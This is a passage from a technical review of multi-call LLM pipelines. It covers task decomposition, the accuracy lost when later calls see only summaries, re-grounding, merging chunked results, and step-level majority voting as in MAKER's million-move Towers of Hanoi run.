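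If each step needs the result of the one before, the steps can't usefully run in parallel. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents (models that act over many steps and see the results) with teams of agents. Larger teams had done steadily better on static tests such as short programming problems. On PlanCraft, a Minecraft planning test, every team arrangement did 39.1% to 70.1% worse than a single agent, according to the summary in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026). That paper attributes the losses to hand-offs, which pass on only a summary of what the previous agent knew. A long sequence can still be split into one step per call, as in MAKER's million-step run, but the benefit then comes from making each step reliable, not from parallel work.

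Some tasks have no known split. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues say their method might struggle with problems in the natural sciences for this reason.

### Giving parts to ordinary code

Sometimes the best way to make a sub-problem easier is to give it to ordinary code instead of the model. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) did this in a 3D scene editor that takes requests in plain English. For each request, the system has to find the objects the request refers to, choose an operation, and extract values such as a size or colour. In the first version, the model did all of this. In the second, code used the text of the request to find the objects and choose the operation, and split requests that contained several operations. The model received the code's results as fixed context and filled in the rest, including the few ambiguous cases.

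Gowda tested nine models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1, on 88 requests. The table shows the results for the smallest model and Fable.

| Part of the job | Done by, in the second version | Smallest model, before → after | Fable 5.1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the objects | Code | 5% → 91% | 68% → 91% |
| Choose the operation | Code | 9% → 86% | 100% → 86% |
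| Extract the values | Model | 68% → 86% | 95% → 91% |
| Handle several operations in one request | Mostly code | 0% → 85% | 85% → 85% |
| Name an unlabelled object | Model | 67% → 67% | 100% → 100% |
| Overall | Both | 27% → 85% | 89% → 90% |

The smallest model gained the most. In the first version, more than half of its responses contained no readable operation, and in the second none had that problem. Its average response shrank from 1,385 tokens to 26, and a full run took 11 seconds instead of 92, although it made 41 calls instead of 31.

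The split helped Fable little. Its overall score rose by one point, which means little because most of the large models' scores come from a single run. Fable had chosen the right operation every time, but the code that replaced it was wrong on 14% of requests. The code makes the same mistakes whichever model it is used with.

Naming an object that has no label was the part of the job that did not split into smaller problems. Scores on it still depended on the model, from 67% for the smallest to 100% for Opus 5.5 and Fable. The code can look up objects only because a person has named them, so part of the saving comes from work that people did in advance. Gowda measured only one application, with 9 to 22 requests for each part of the job.

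### Two hard cases

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes depends on the idea of multiplying together any finite list of primes and adding one, which gives a number with a prime factor not on the list. Suppose a model had to find this proof from scratch, and the problem was split into assuming a complete list, finding a number greater than 1 that no prime on the list divides, and drawing the conclusion. The second step would be as hard as the whole problem. If the split included the instruction to multiply the primes and add one, the hard part would move to the call that writes the split. Either way, one factor in the formula is as small as the chance of solving the problem directly, so a single pass through the pipeline cannot do better than a direct attempt.

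Extra calls can still help with such a proof, but mostly through repetition. If the model finds the idea in 10% of attempts, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of including at least one success, provided something can recognise it. Splitting lets these attempts use less compute if they cover only the hard part and leave the routine steps to separate calls afterwards. Repetition doesn't help if the proof needs a fact that the model does not know.

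When parts of a document refer to each other, splitting it can also separate passages that need to be read together. *A New HOPE* (2025), a paper on cutting up texts, gives an example in which one passage says that Joe, as a professional driver, may exceed the speed limit, and another says that exceptions to the limit apply only in the daytime. A call that reads only the first passage will conclude that Joe may speed at midnight, even if it reads that passage correctly, because the program cut the text between the two.

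Xu and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They split inputs of 128,000 tokens and tested models from 2024. Splitting beat a single call at finding numbers, answering questions and summarising. Weaker models that read pieces often beat GPT-4o reading everything at once. But splitting did worse than the best single call at working out which character's name was missing from a long script, because the clues were spread over the whole text. Overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens made little difference across the tasks.

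If the references in a document lead to a few known places, such as the definitions in a contract, a program can put those passages in every prompt. If the references could lead anywhere, it can split the questions instead of the document, so that each call reads the whole text and answers one question. Asking twenty questions about a 50,000-token contract this way would take a million tokens of input, which cost $5 at Anthropic's normal price for Opus 5. One call that asks all twenty would cost 25 cents. If the separate calls run one after another, the discount for repeated text would cut the $5 to about 79 cents. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it could be cheaper still to put the easy questions in one call and give separate calls only to those that need long reasoning.

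## Passing results between calls and merging them

When a pipeline splits the questions instead of the contract, every call receives the whole text. Most pipelines give later calls less than that, so those calls lack anything an earlier call left out.

### What a later call can see

In the simplest chain, each call after the first receives only the previous call's output. Least-to-most prompting gives each call all the earlier answers. In Decomposed Prompting, the call that writes the questions keeps the original task throughout, while the calls that answer them receive only their own question. A pipeline can also give a later call the original problem along with the previous output, a technique called re-grounding.

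Suppose a farm has 40 hens, 12 more hens than ducks, and three times as many geese as ducks. How many birds are there? There are 28 ducks and 84 geese, so the answer is 152. Suppose the first call is instructed to list the quantities and the question, and it writes "hens 40, ducks 12, geese 3, find the total". Every number on the list comes from the problem. The second call adds them correctly and answers 55. It can't detect the mistake because it receives only the list, which leaves out how the numbers are related.

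Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy pipelines lose this way. They ran each pipeline twice on the same problems, with the same model, calls, instructions and output limit. In the strict version, every call after the first saw only the previous output. In the re-grounded version, it saw the original problem as well. The decomposition tax is the difference:

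tax = accuracy with every stage re-grounded − accuracy of the strict chain

The tax for a single stage is the chain's accuracy with only that stage re-grounded, minus the strict chain's accuracy. Bu and colleagues point out that a strict chain drops older outputs as well as the original problem, so the tax includes the accuracy lost from dropping both.

### How large the tax is

Bu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on two math benchmarks. GSM-Hard is a harder rewrite of the GSM8K school problems, and MATH-500 is a set of competition problems. They used 200 problems for each combination of model, benchmark and pipeline. The main pipeline has four stages. The first call lists the quantities and the question, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format.

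Google's gemma-3-12B had the largest tax in the main tests, 40.5 points on MATH-500. The table also includes the three newest models in the study.

| Model, on MATH-500 | Strict chain | Every stage re-grounded | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

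Of the 20 models that ran the four-stage pipeline, 17 showed a clear tax on MATH-500 and 16 did on GSM-Hard. Because the problems are short, the re-grounded version used a median of only 1.17 times as many tokens as the strict one.

But the single call did even better in every row. When a single call beat the strict chain by more than 5 points, re-grounding closed a median of 63% of the gap. With the four-stage pipeline, the re-grounded version was on average 12 points less accurate than a single call and beat it in only 17 of 104 comparisons. The real gap may be larger, because some single calls hit the output limit before finishing. A single call is therefore the better choice for problems of this size. The accuracy lost by splitting matters for tasks that have to be split for another reason.

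Re-grounding makes a prompt longer as well as more informative, and the extra length alone might have helped. Bu and colleagues checked this with a placebo on GSM-Hard. They showed later stages the original problem with at most one word visible and the rest blanked out, keeping its layout and word count. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as real re-grounding, and accuracy fell by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points on the three models they tried. With half the words visible there was still almost no gain, and with three quarters visible the models recovered 15% to 40% of the tax. That makes sense because word problems are seldom solvable with half the words missing. They did not run a placebo on MATH-500, where the taxes were largest, or test letting the strict chain use the extra tokens for something else, such as a second attempt.

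### What the earlier call should keep

The wording of one instruction accounts for much of the tax. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues changed only what the first call had to pass on and whether it wrote prose or a list. These are the taxes for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in percentage points:

| Instruction to the first call | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
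| Keep "every relationship stated between them" as well | 4.5 | 7.0 |

For the farm problem, the longer instruction would add "hens = ducks + 12" and "geese = 3 × ducks" to the list, giving the second call all the necessary information. The extra clause lowered the tax of the list version for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. It adds only a few tokens, so there is little reason to leave it out.

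Part of the effect comes from a poor fit between the instruction and the problems, since many competition problems probably contain few "numerical quantities" to list. When Bu and colleagues removed the mathematical vocabulary from the three-stage prompts, most of the tax on the short list disappeared. But the same rewording did not reduce gemma-3-12B's tax in a four-stage pipeline, so bad wording can't explain all of it.

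A call can misread a message even when the message is complete. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) looks at pipelines in which one call drafts, another checks and a third revises. The word "previous" in the checker's feedback may refer to a different draft by the time the revising call reads it. The test had only ten base examples, but the prompt can easily avoid the ambiguity by naming the draft, for instance "draft 2", instead of calling it the previous one.

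### Where to show the problem again

If only one stage can be re-grounded, a later stage may be a better choice than an early one, even though later stages build on earlier ones. Bu and colleagues tested a pipeline in which the first call restated the problem in full, the second condensed it into a list, and the third solved it from the list. On both benchmarks and all seven models, re-grounding the third call helped more than re-grounding the second. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding every stage gained 25.0 points, re-grounding only the third call gained 23.5, and re-grounding only the second lost 2.5.

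Re-grounding the second call, by showing it the problem again, lowered scores on MATH-500 by 0.5 to 7 points on all seven models compared with no re-grounding. The second call already had a full restatement, so the problem added little information, and the instructions for that call were still to condense. It was the third call that lacked information.

Bu and colleagues also tried and failed to predict which stage would lose the most. They expected a condensed message to hurt a stage that may only write down an expression, but not one that may reason its way back to what is missing. They fixed seven predictions in advance and then ran two new pipelines, one of which sent the same kind of condensed list to both types of stage. The stage that could reason lost more on all four models, for example 46 points against 9 on gemma-3-12B. This makes sense in hindsight, since reasoning can't recover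 "12 more than it has ducks" from the number 12. The reasoning stage also solved the problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether it lost more because it could reason or because it was the solver.

Someone with a few hundred test questions can run the strict chain, then re-ground one stage at a time to see which change helps. A test of 200 questions measures the accuracy loss only to within about 5.5 points either way, so small differences between stages are unreliable.

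Bu and colleagues preregistered predictions for a different main claim, about software that would choose which stages to re-ground. They withdrew those predictions after the runs had ended, and only then wrote down how they would group their statistical tests. A 40-point difference does not depend on the grouping, but the smaller effects deserve some caution. The setting is also narrow, with modest-sized models solving mathematics problems in chains of stages. On the one other task that gave usable results, joining the last letters of words, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, and in one the strict chain did better. Bu and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment with a model from Anthropic's Claude family, which averaged 85.6% on four question-answering tasks when it answered sub-questions in one context and 81.8% when it answered each in a fresh one. Stronger models may lose closer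 to 4 points on ordinary questions, though nobody has repeated the full comparison on current commercial models.

### When a short message is good enough

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general reason to expect a loss. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single call could read, and M a message that another call writes from C. Then

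I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A summary can't hold more information about the answer than the text it came from, so an ideal reader would always do at least as well with the full text.

Unlike ideal readers, real models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this loss against the loss from handing work to a fresh agent. In their running example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Its chance of a mistake is about 1% on the first transaction, 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th, because each step adds 400 tokens to its context. Alternatively, a fresh agent takes over every five transactions, starting from a 300-token summary, and each handoff multiplies the chance of success by about 0.98. The table gives the chance of getting the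 whole ledger right, and its last column assumes a larger loss per handoff.

| Transactions | One agent throughout | Fresh agent every five, 2% lost per handoff | Fresh agent every five, 10% lost per handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 78% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 16% | 3% |

Handing over starts to help at about ten transactions with good summaries, and somewhere between 20 and 100 with poor ones. These rates are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen measured both losses for one model on a real version of the task. They predicted from those measurements that agents working five steps each would overtake a single agent at a depth of 10. When they ran depths of 20, 50 and 100, the agents that handed over did better each time, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They did not test depths below 20, so the break-even point is untested.

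A ledger probably suits handoffs unusually well, because a running balance and a few open items sum up most of what came before. The same goes for MAKER's million-step puzzle, where each call needs only the current state. A competition problem is less suited to handoffs, because it fits easily in one context and a summary can easily drop a condition the solution depends on.

### Merging parallel parts

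When calls run in parallel, the merge call receives several messages at once. Besta and colleagues concluded from their experiments that combining partial results is usually easier than solving a large task from scratch. The runs printed in their paper support this for set intersection, but less so for sorting, where every merge contained a mistake. In both tasks the parts were also independent. For example, one half of a list of digits can be sorted without seeing the other half.

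Long documents are harder, and the simplest ways of merging ignore the difficulty. Many applications put a question to each chunk of a document separately and then return the answer from the first chunk, according to *ChunkRank* (2026). Xu and colleagues sort the possible errors into three kinds:

- Task noise comes from links between chunks. It is what the pipeline would lose even if every chunk's call and the merge call did as well as possible, given what the chunks' calls may pass on.
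- Aggregator noise comes from a merge call that combines good partial answers badly.
- Model noise comes from mistakes in the partial answers themselves, which tend to increase with the length of the text a call reads.

The fractions of the score left by each kind of noise multiply together, like the chances of splitting, solving and merging correctly. If task noise and aggregator noise each leave 90% of the score and model noise leaves 80%, the pipeline keeps about 65%. Smaller chunks reduce model noise but can increase task noise, because they cut more links between parts of the input.

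The next table compares one call that reads 128,000 tokens with the best of seven chunk sizes, for two models from 2024. Scores run from 0 to 1. Summaries always score low because the measure counts words shared with a reference summary.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, one call | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, one call | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by its key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
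| Find the k-th smallest or largest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions about a text | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Summarise | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name the missing character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The lookup task has no task noise, since one chunk contains the whole answer, and splitting eliminated the model noise. No chunk size helped with the script, whose clues are scattered. Picking the best of seven sizes makes the split versions look slightly better than they are, but the age of the models is a bigger caveat. Llama 3.1 70B could look up a value perfectly in 32,000 tokens and failed 85% of the time at 128,000. Newer models probably fail only at longer inputs, in which case the single-call results would be much better today.

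### What the parts should send

Xu and colleagues tie task noise to what the parts may pass on, so a pipeline's designer has some control over it. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which the wrong kind of message contains no information about the answer. One call is given the type of connector a customer ordered, another is given the type the warehouse delivered, and the task is to decide whether they match. There are two types, both equally likely. If each call reports the probability of a match, each correctly reports 50% regardless of the type it was given, and no merger can work out the answer from those two reports. If the calls report the connector types instead, the merger only has to compare them.

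In a fuller version of this test that also involved capacities and temperatures, combining the separate probabilities by formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. A model that received the underlying facts got all 60 right. Passing only probabilities works when the parts are independent pieces of evidence, such as three sensors that each give a noisy reading of the same machine. For most documents, it is safer to pass on the facts behind a conclusion too.

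Zhou, Li and colleagues had built this into a pipeline two years earlier. In *LLM×MapReduce* (2024), the call for each chunk returns the relevant facts, its reasoning, an answer and a confidence score out of 5, or "NO INFORMATION". The facts and reasoning help to combine evidence spread over several chunks, and the scores help to resolve contradictions between chunks. Every prompt contains the same worked examples so that the scores are comparable. For example, if a text says that Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete, "Jerry can swim" gets 5, "Jerry will become an athlete in the future" gets 3.5 and "Jerry can play chess" gets 0.

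With this pipeline, a Llama 3 model that could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time averaged 68.7 on a benchmark of texts over 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4 averaged 57.3 in a single call. Removing the structured messages and the shared scoring examples lowered the score by 35 points on finding numbers, 16 on debugging code and 15 on understanding English texts, but by only about 2 on plain retrieval, where the merger needs little beyond the answer.

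Another option is to tell each call what the others need. Chu and Shen gave one call a table of up to 64 entries and another call the code to look up, with only 64 tokens for messages. When the call with the table had to write first, the pair answered 74 of 100 questions. When it received the code first, it could send the one relevant entry, and the pair answered all 100. In a document pipeline, this means putting the final question in every chunk's prompt instead of asking for a general summary. The receiving model can still make mistakes when the message contains everything it needs. With a table of 1,024 entries in a compact code, the whole table fitted into the message, but the reader got 3 of 25 lookups wrong until it had a larger allowance for reasoning.

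### Re-grounding a merge

Merge calls can also reread the original text, but this is expensive for long documents. For the 50,000-token contract, it would add 25 cents to each merge call, or 2.5 cents with the discount for repeated text. If the document is too long for one call, a merge call can't reread all of it.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, showed the merge call selected passages instead. They summarised books and court documents of more than 100,000 tokens by summarising chunks of 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly merging neighbouring summaries until one was left. Repeated merging can amplify invented details, since the model treats the previous summaries as fact in each round. The scores here are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and measure how well the facts in a summary match those in one written by an expert.

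| What the merge call reads | Court documents | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Summaries and extracted source sentences | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Extracted source sentences only | 42.7 | 23.5 |

Adding the sentences to the summaries helped a little, but using them instead of the summaries did a lot of harm. Ou and Lapata found that summaries made only from passages focused on side details such as casual dialogue. They also checked the claims in the summaries of one novel by hand, and found that 73% were correct with summaries and sentences together, 59% with summaries alone and 49% with sentences alone. One book is a small sample, but the ranking matches the scores.

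The gain is much smaller than those Bu and colleagues measured, perhaps because a few sentences restore only a small part of a book, whereas a re-grounded call on a maths problem gets the whole problem back. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) keeps the full text outside the prompt, in a programming session, where the model writes code to search it, cut out pieces and send them to further calls. Nothing gets lost in a summary, because the model can always go back to the source. But it has to detect that it needs to, and the second call in the farm problem had three numbers and a plausible sum, with nothing to indicate that it should check the source.

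## Repeating a step and voting on the answer

The next call uses the wrong total from the farm problem. If each step in a chain of s steps is right with probability p, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the whole chain is right with probability p^s.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.0027% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
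| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Real chains do not follow the formula exactly, because agents sometimes recover and because mistakes cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorts 6,967 mistakes from long agent runs. After the first mistake, the agents recovered in 30.5% of runs and never detected it in 38.5%. One wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Counting every wrong step in finished runs therefore gives too low an estimate of p, since many of those mistakes follow from the first one.

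Suppose a chain has 100 steps with p = 0.9 and a target of 95% for the whole chain. Rerunning the chain until it succeeds would take about 37,600 runs on average, or 3.8 million calls, and would require some way to recognise the correct result. If a program could detect each mistake as it happened, the pipeline could repeat only that step, and the whole chain would take about 111 calls. Most tasks have no such program, so the pipeline has to judge each step from the attempts themselves.

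### Voting until one answer leads

MAKER, the system that completed a million-step puzzle, repeats each step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 4, a step takes four votes if they all agree. If one of the first four disagrees, MAKER keeps sampling until one answer leads by four, which takes at least six votes in total. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this rule from sequential testing in statistics and derived its success rate from the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler plays until one side runs out of money.

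The success rate is easy to derive for two competing answers. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, then swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so it also holds for the vote as a whole:

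P(step) = p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k)

At p = 0.9, the odds that a single attempt is right are 9 to 1. A margin of 4 raises them to 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

The average number of votes is also simple. Each vote moves the lead of the right answer by 2p − 1 on average, so a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. For the 100-step example this gives:

| Margin k | One step right | All 100 steps right | Calls per step | Calls in total |
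|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 90% | 0.0027% | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 29% | 2.4 | 244 |
| 3 | 99.86% | 87% | 3.7 | 374 |
| 4 | 99.985% | 98.5% | 5.0 | 500 |
| 5 | 99.998% | 99.8% | 6.2 | 625 |

The smallest margin that reaches a target t for the whole chain is the next whole number above

ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1−p)/p)

With t = 0.95 and s = 100, the numerator is −7.58 and the denominator is −2.20. Their ratio is 3.45, which rounds up to k = 4. Because of the rounding, the chain reaches 98.5% instead of the required 95%.

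Voting takes 500 calls where restarting takes 3.8 million, but restarting can take fewer calls on short chains. A ten-step chain succeeds 35% of the time, so restarting takes about three runs, or 29 calls, on average, while voting with k = 3 takes 37. Restarting still needs a way to recognise a correct result.

The margin k grows slowly with the number of steps s. To meet the same target, a chain ten times as long needs each step to fail a tenth as often, and at p = 0.9 one more vote of margin cuts the failure rate by a factor of nine. At this p, 1,000 steps need k = 5 and about 6,250 calls, and a million steps need k = 8 and about 10 million calls. The margin grows in proportion to ln s, and the total number of calls in proportion to s × ln s.

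These formulas assume that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Meyerson and colleagues treat this as the worst case, since wrong votes are easier to beat when they are spread over several answers. When they are, the right answer can win even if p is below one half, as long as no wrong answer is more common. The formulas also assume that every step has the same p and that attempts are independent, and these two assumptions cause most of the problems in practice.

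### How many steps to put in one call

Each call could also do several steps at once. The votes then have to match on every step in the block, and matches become rare. With ten steps per call and p = 0.9, only 35% of attempts get the whole block right. Meyerson and colleagues derive an approximate cost for blocks of m steps, where c is the cost of writing one step:

cost ≈ c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

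The term p^(m−1) makes the cost rise exponentially with m. Applied to the 100-step example, with the smallest sufficient k for each block size, the formula gives:

| Steps per call | Margin k | Calls | Steps written in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 3 | 114 | 570 |
| 10 | 3 | 97 | 965 |
| 20 | 3 | 138 | 2,770 |
| 100 | 2 | 83,000 | 8.3 million |

Meyerson and colleagues conclude that each call should do a single step. That is right if the price of a call depends only on the steps it writes, as their formula assumes, but every call also carries its instructions. In this example, five steps per call would mean writing 14% more but sending the instructions 114 times instead of 500, which could easily be cheaper. Small blocks are clearly better than large ones, but the choice between one step and five depends on the length of the instructions. It also depends on p, since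 a model that gets 99.9% of steps right could do far longer blocks before its attempts stopped matching.

### A million moves without a mistake

In Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution in one response failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's summary of its own laboratory's work on MAKER.

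In MAKER, each call makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk, and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model writes the move and the resulting positions, and two votes count as the same only if both match exactly. The program then passes the winning positions to the next call.

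Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by projecting the cost of the whole run with each candidate. They estimated each candidate's p from its mistakes on a random sample of steps, then put p and the model's price into the cost formula. The error rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew, and small models that do not reason before answering made about as few mistakes as more advanced ones. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token among the company's models and o3-mini had the lowest error rate, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that hosted it was less reliable.

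The choice of model depends on both price and accuracy. For a million steps and a 95% target, a model with p = 0.8 needs a margin of 13 and about 22 calls per step, while one with p = 0.99 needs a margin of 4 and about four calls. The less accurate model saves money only if it costs less than about a fifth as much per call. Accuracy above 0.99 adds little benefit. Meyerson and colleagues point out that a costlier reasoning model would have been more expensive than gpt-4.1-mini with voting, even if it made no mistakes and needed only one call per step.

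With gpt-4.1-mini, the formula gave a margin of k = 3. If one attempt in a thousand is wrong, a margin of 2 would complete the puzzle about 35% of the time and a margin of 3 about 99.9%. The program drew three responses per step in parallel, the first at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1, and drew more wherever they disagreed. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round, so nearly all of the calls came in the first three rounds, which took just over three million. Every one of the 1,048,575 moves was correct. The same votes would also have given a perfect result under a weaker rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes.

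Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt because they wanted to measure how far a system can carry out instructions without a mistake, separately from its ability to find a strategy. This is their answer to the objections that a few lines of code solve the puzzle and that the model did no planning. They add that models asked to find their own strategy propose this one most often. Another objection is that real tasks tolerate a few mistakes. They reply that some safety-critical tasks do not, and that a test that allows no mistakes reveals rare errors other tests would miss.

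These are good answers on error correction, but the puzzle is unusually well suited to that method because a few lines of text describe the whole situation, a simple rule determines every move, and a program can tell whether two answers match. Cognizant says that MAKER executes a known plan and that creative reasoning is the next step.

In a smaller experiment, the model also proposed the splits. The task was to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, which is hard for models without tools. A call to gpt-4.1-mini divided the problem into two simpler ones and gave a way to combine them, and the program repeated this on the parts down to a fixed depth. For each split, small answer and merge, the program drew 2k − 1 candidates, then used further calls to vote among them until one had k votes. Accuracy rose with k until the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit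 ones, well above the accuracy of a single call. This result is encouraging because the model had to choose among different candidates, which is harder than counting identical ones. But multiplication has a textbook method for splitting it, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that have none.

### Votes that are not independent

Suppose n attempts each have a probability p of being right, and c is the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if one attempt's success reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The variance of the share of correct votes is then

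p(1−p)/n × (1 + (n−1)c)

With c = 0 this shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is why a majority of many independent votes is so reliable. With c above 0 it never falls below p(1−p)c. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, express the same thing as a number of equivalent independent votes:

equivalent votes = n / (1 + (n−1)c)

For example, eight attempts with c = 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones, and adding more attempts can never raise this above 1/c, or 3.3.

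Yu and colleagues measured c for three small open models on GSM8K, the school math benchmark, with 32 attempts per question. The table compares the actual accuracy of a majority vote with the accuracy it would have had if the attempts were independent.

| Model | Vote of 32, if independent | Vote of 32, measured | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0% | 81.9% | 1.7 |
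| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.9% | 79.3% | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.6% | 42.4% | 2.1 |

The Qwen model was right 79.2% of the time on a single attempt, so voting over 32 attempts added less than three percentage points. Mistral was right on fewer than half of its attempts, so voting would have lowered its accuracy if the attempts had been independent. The correlation between attempts helped because Mistral was reliably right on some questions, and voting preserved those correct answers.

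Attempts at the same question are independent, because the software draws each one separately. The correlation appears when all the questions are taken together, because some are easy for the model and others hard. If a model is right 80% of the time on every question, voting over enough attempts will bring its accuracy close to 100%. If it is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing.

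*Odds Law* (2026) shows that as the number of votes grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which the success rate is below one half. If the success rate is above one half in every case, voting still converges on the right answer, only more slowly. The equivalent number of votes is therefore a good warning sign, but it does not show whether more attempts will help, because that depends on how many cases have a success rate below one half.

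This limit is severe in a chain, because one bad step is enough to make the whole chain fail. Suppose 99 of the 100 steps have p = 0.9, but the other has p = 0.4 and the model gives the same wrong answer the remaining 60% of the time. Voting with k = 4 lowers the success rate on that step from 40% to 16%, and k = 8 lowers it to 4%. The average single-attempt success rate over all steps is still 89.5%, so a designer who measures only the average would expect the chain to work.

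### Discarding suspicious responses

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 random steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. This was a sensible test of whether errors were independent, but it covered only about 1% of the puzzle's steps, so it could easily have missed a few unusually hard ones.

If mistakes were independent and equally likely everywhere, the first two votes in the full run should both be wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. With a generous length limit and a program that repaired badly formatted responses, there were many more of these double errors.

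MAKER reduces them by discarding two kinds of response and drawing again. One is any response longer than 750 tokens. Short responses were wrong about 0.1% of the time, while those longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. In one example, the model mistook a disk underneath another for one it could move, and found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one. It then repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit of an earlier setting. A normal response to another step took 256 tokens.

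The other kind of response to discard is any in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues found that badly formatted answers tended to come from confused reasoning, although the usual practice is to repair them on the assumption that an error such as a missing bracket is unrelated to the content. Discarding a response wastes little computation when each call covers only one step. If a share v of the responses pass, the run needs on average 1/v times as many calls.

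Discarding hardly changed the average error rate, since so few responses were overlong, but it did cut the number of double errors, which matters more. Part of that reduction probably came from checking more than format, since the strict program also rejected any response whose new positions lost or duplicated one of the 20 disks. A pipeline for another task would need its own version of that check. It would also need a carefully chosen length limit, because a long response to a harder step may be necessary.

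Step 10,241 was still far harder than the rest and took 18 rounds of voting, the most of any step. One peg had disk 2 on top and disk 14 at the bottom, and the correct move was to move disk 2. In the wrong answers, the model read the list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers put disk 13 in different places in the list, so their votes were split between two candidates. If the program had compared only the moves, it would have counted the wrong votes together. The correct answer won, and its lead kept growing as more samples were drawn. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than others, and they acknowledge that one such step can make a long run fail.

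### Where voting on single steps breaks down

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found many such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a row of n red pieces and a row of n blue ones swap places by sliding and jumping. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé gave OpenAI's o4-mini the winning strategy and had it make one move per call, as in MAKER. At n = 11, or 143 moves, it finished 14% of runs without voting and 76% with a voting margin of 3. At n = 12, or 168 moves, it finished no runs without voting and 16% with the same margin.

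Voting on each step worked for a million moves in Towers of Hanoi but mostly failed after fewer than 200 in Checkers Jumping. In Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few. On those few steps, o4-mini made the same mistake across attempts, so voting selected the wrong move.

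The typical mistake was a trivial copying error, in which the model left one piece out of a long row of identical red pieces. Disks have numbers, so a model is less likely to omit one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces too, though they did not test this.

Their experiment did not discard suspicious responses as MAKER does, which matters for the comparison. They doubt that doing so would catch errors the model makes confidently. But an answer that omits a piece gives a board that is too short, and a program can detect that as easily as a missing disk. A rule that counts the pieces would probably have corrected many of the votes that went wrong this way, though it would not catch a wrong move that leaves the board complete.

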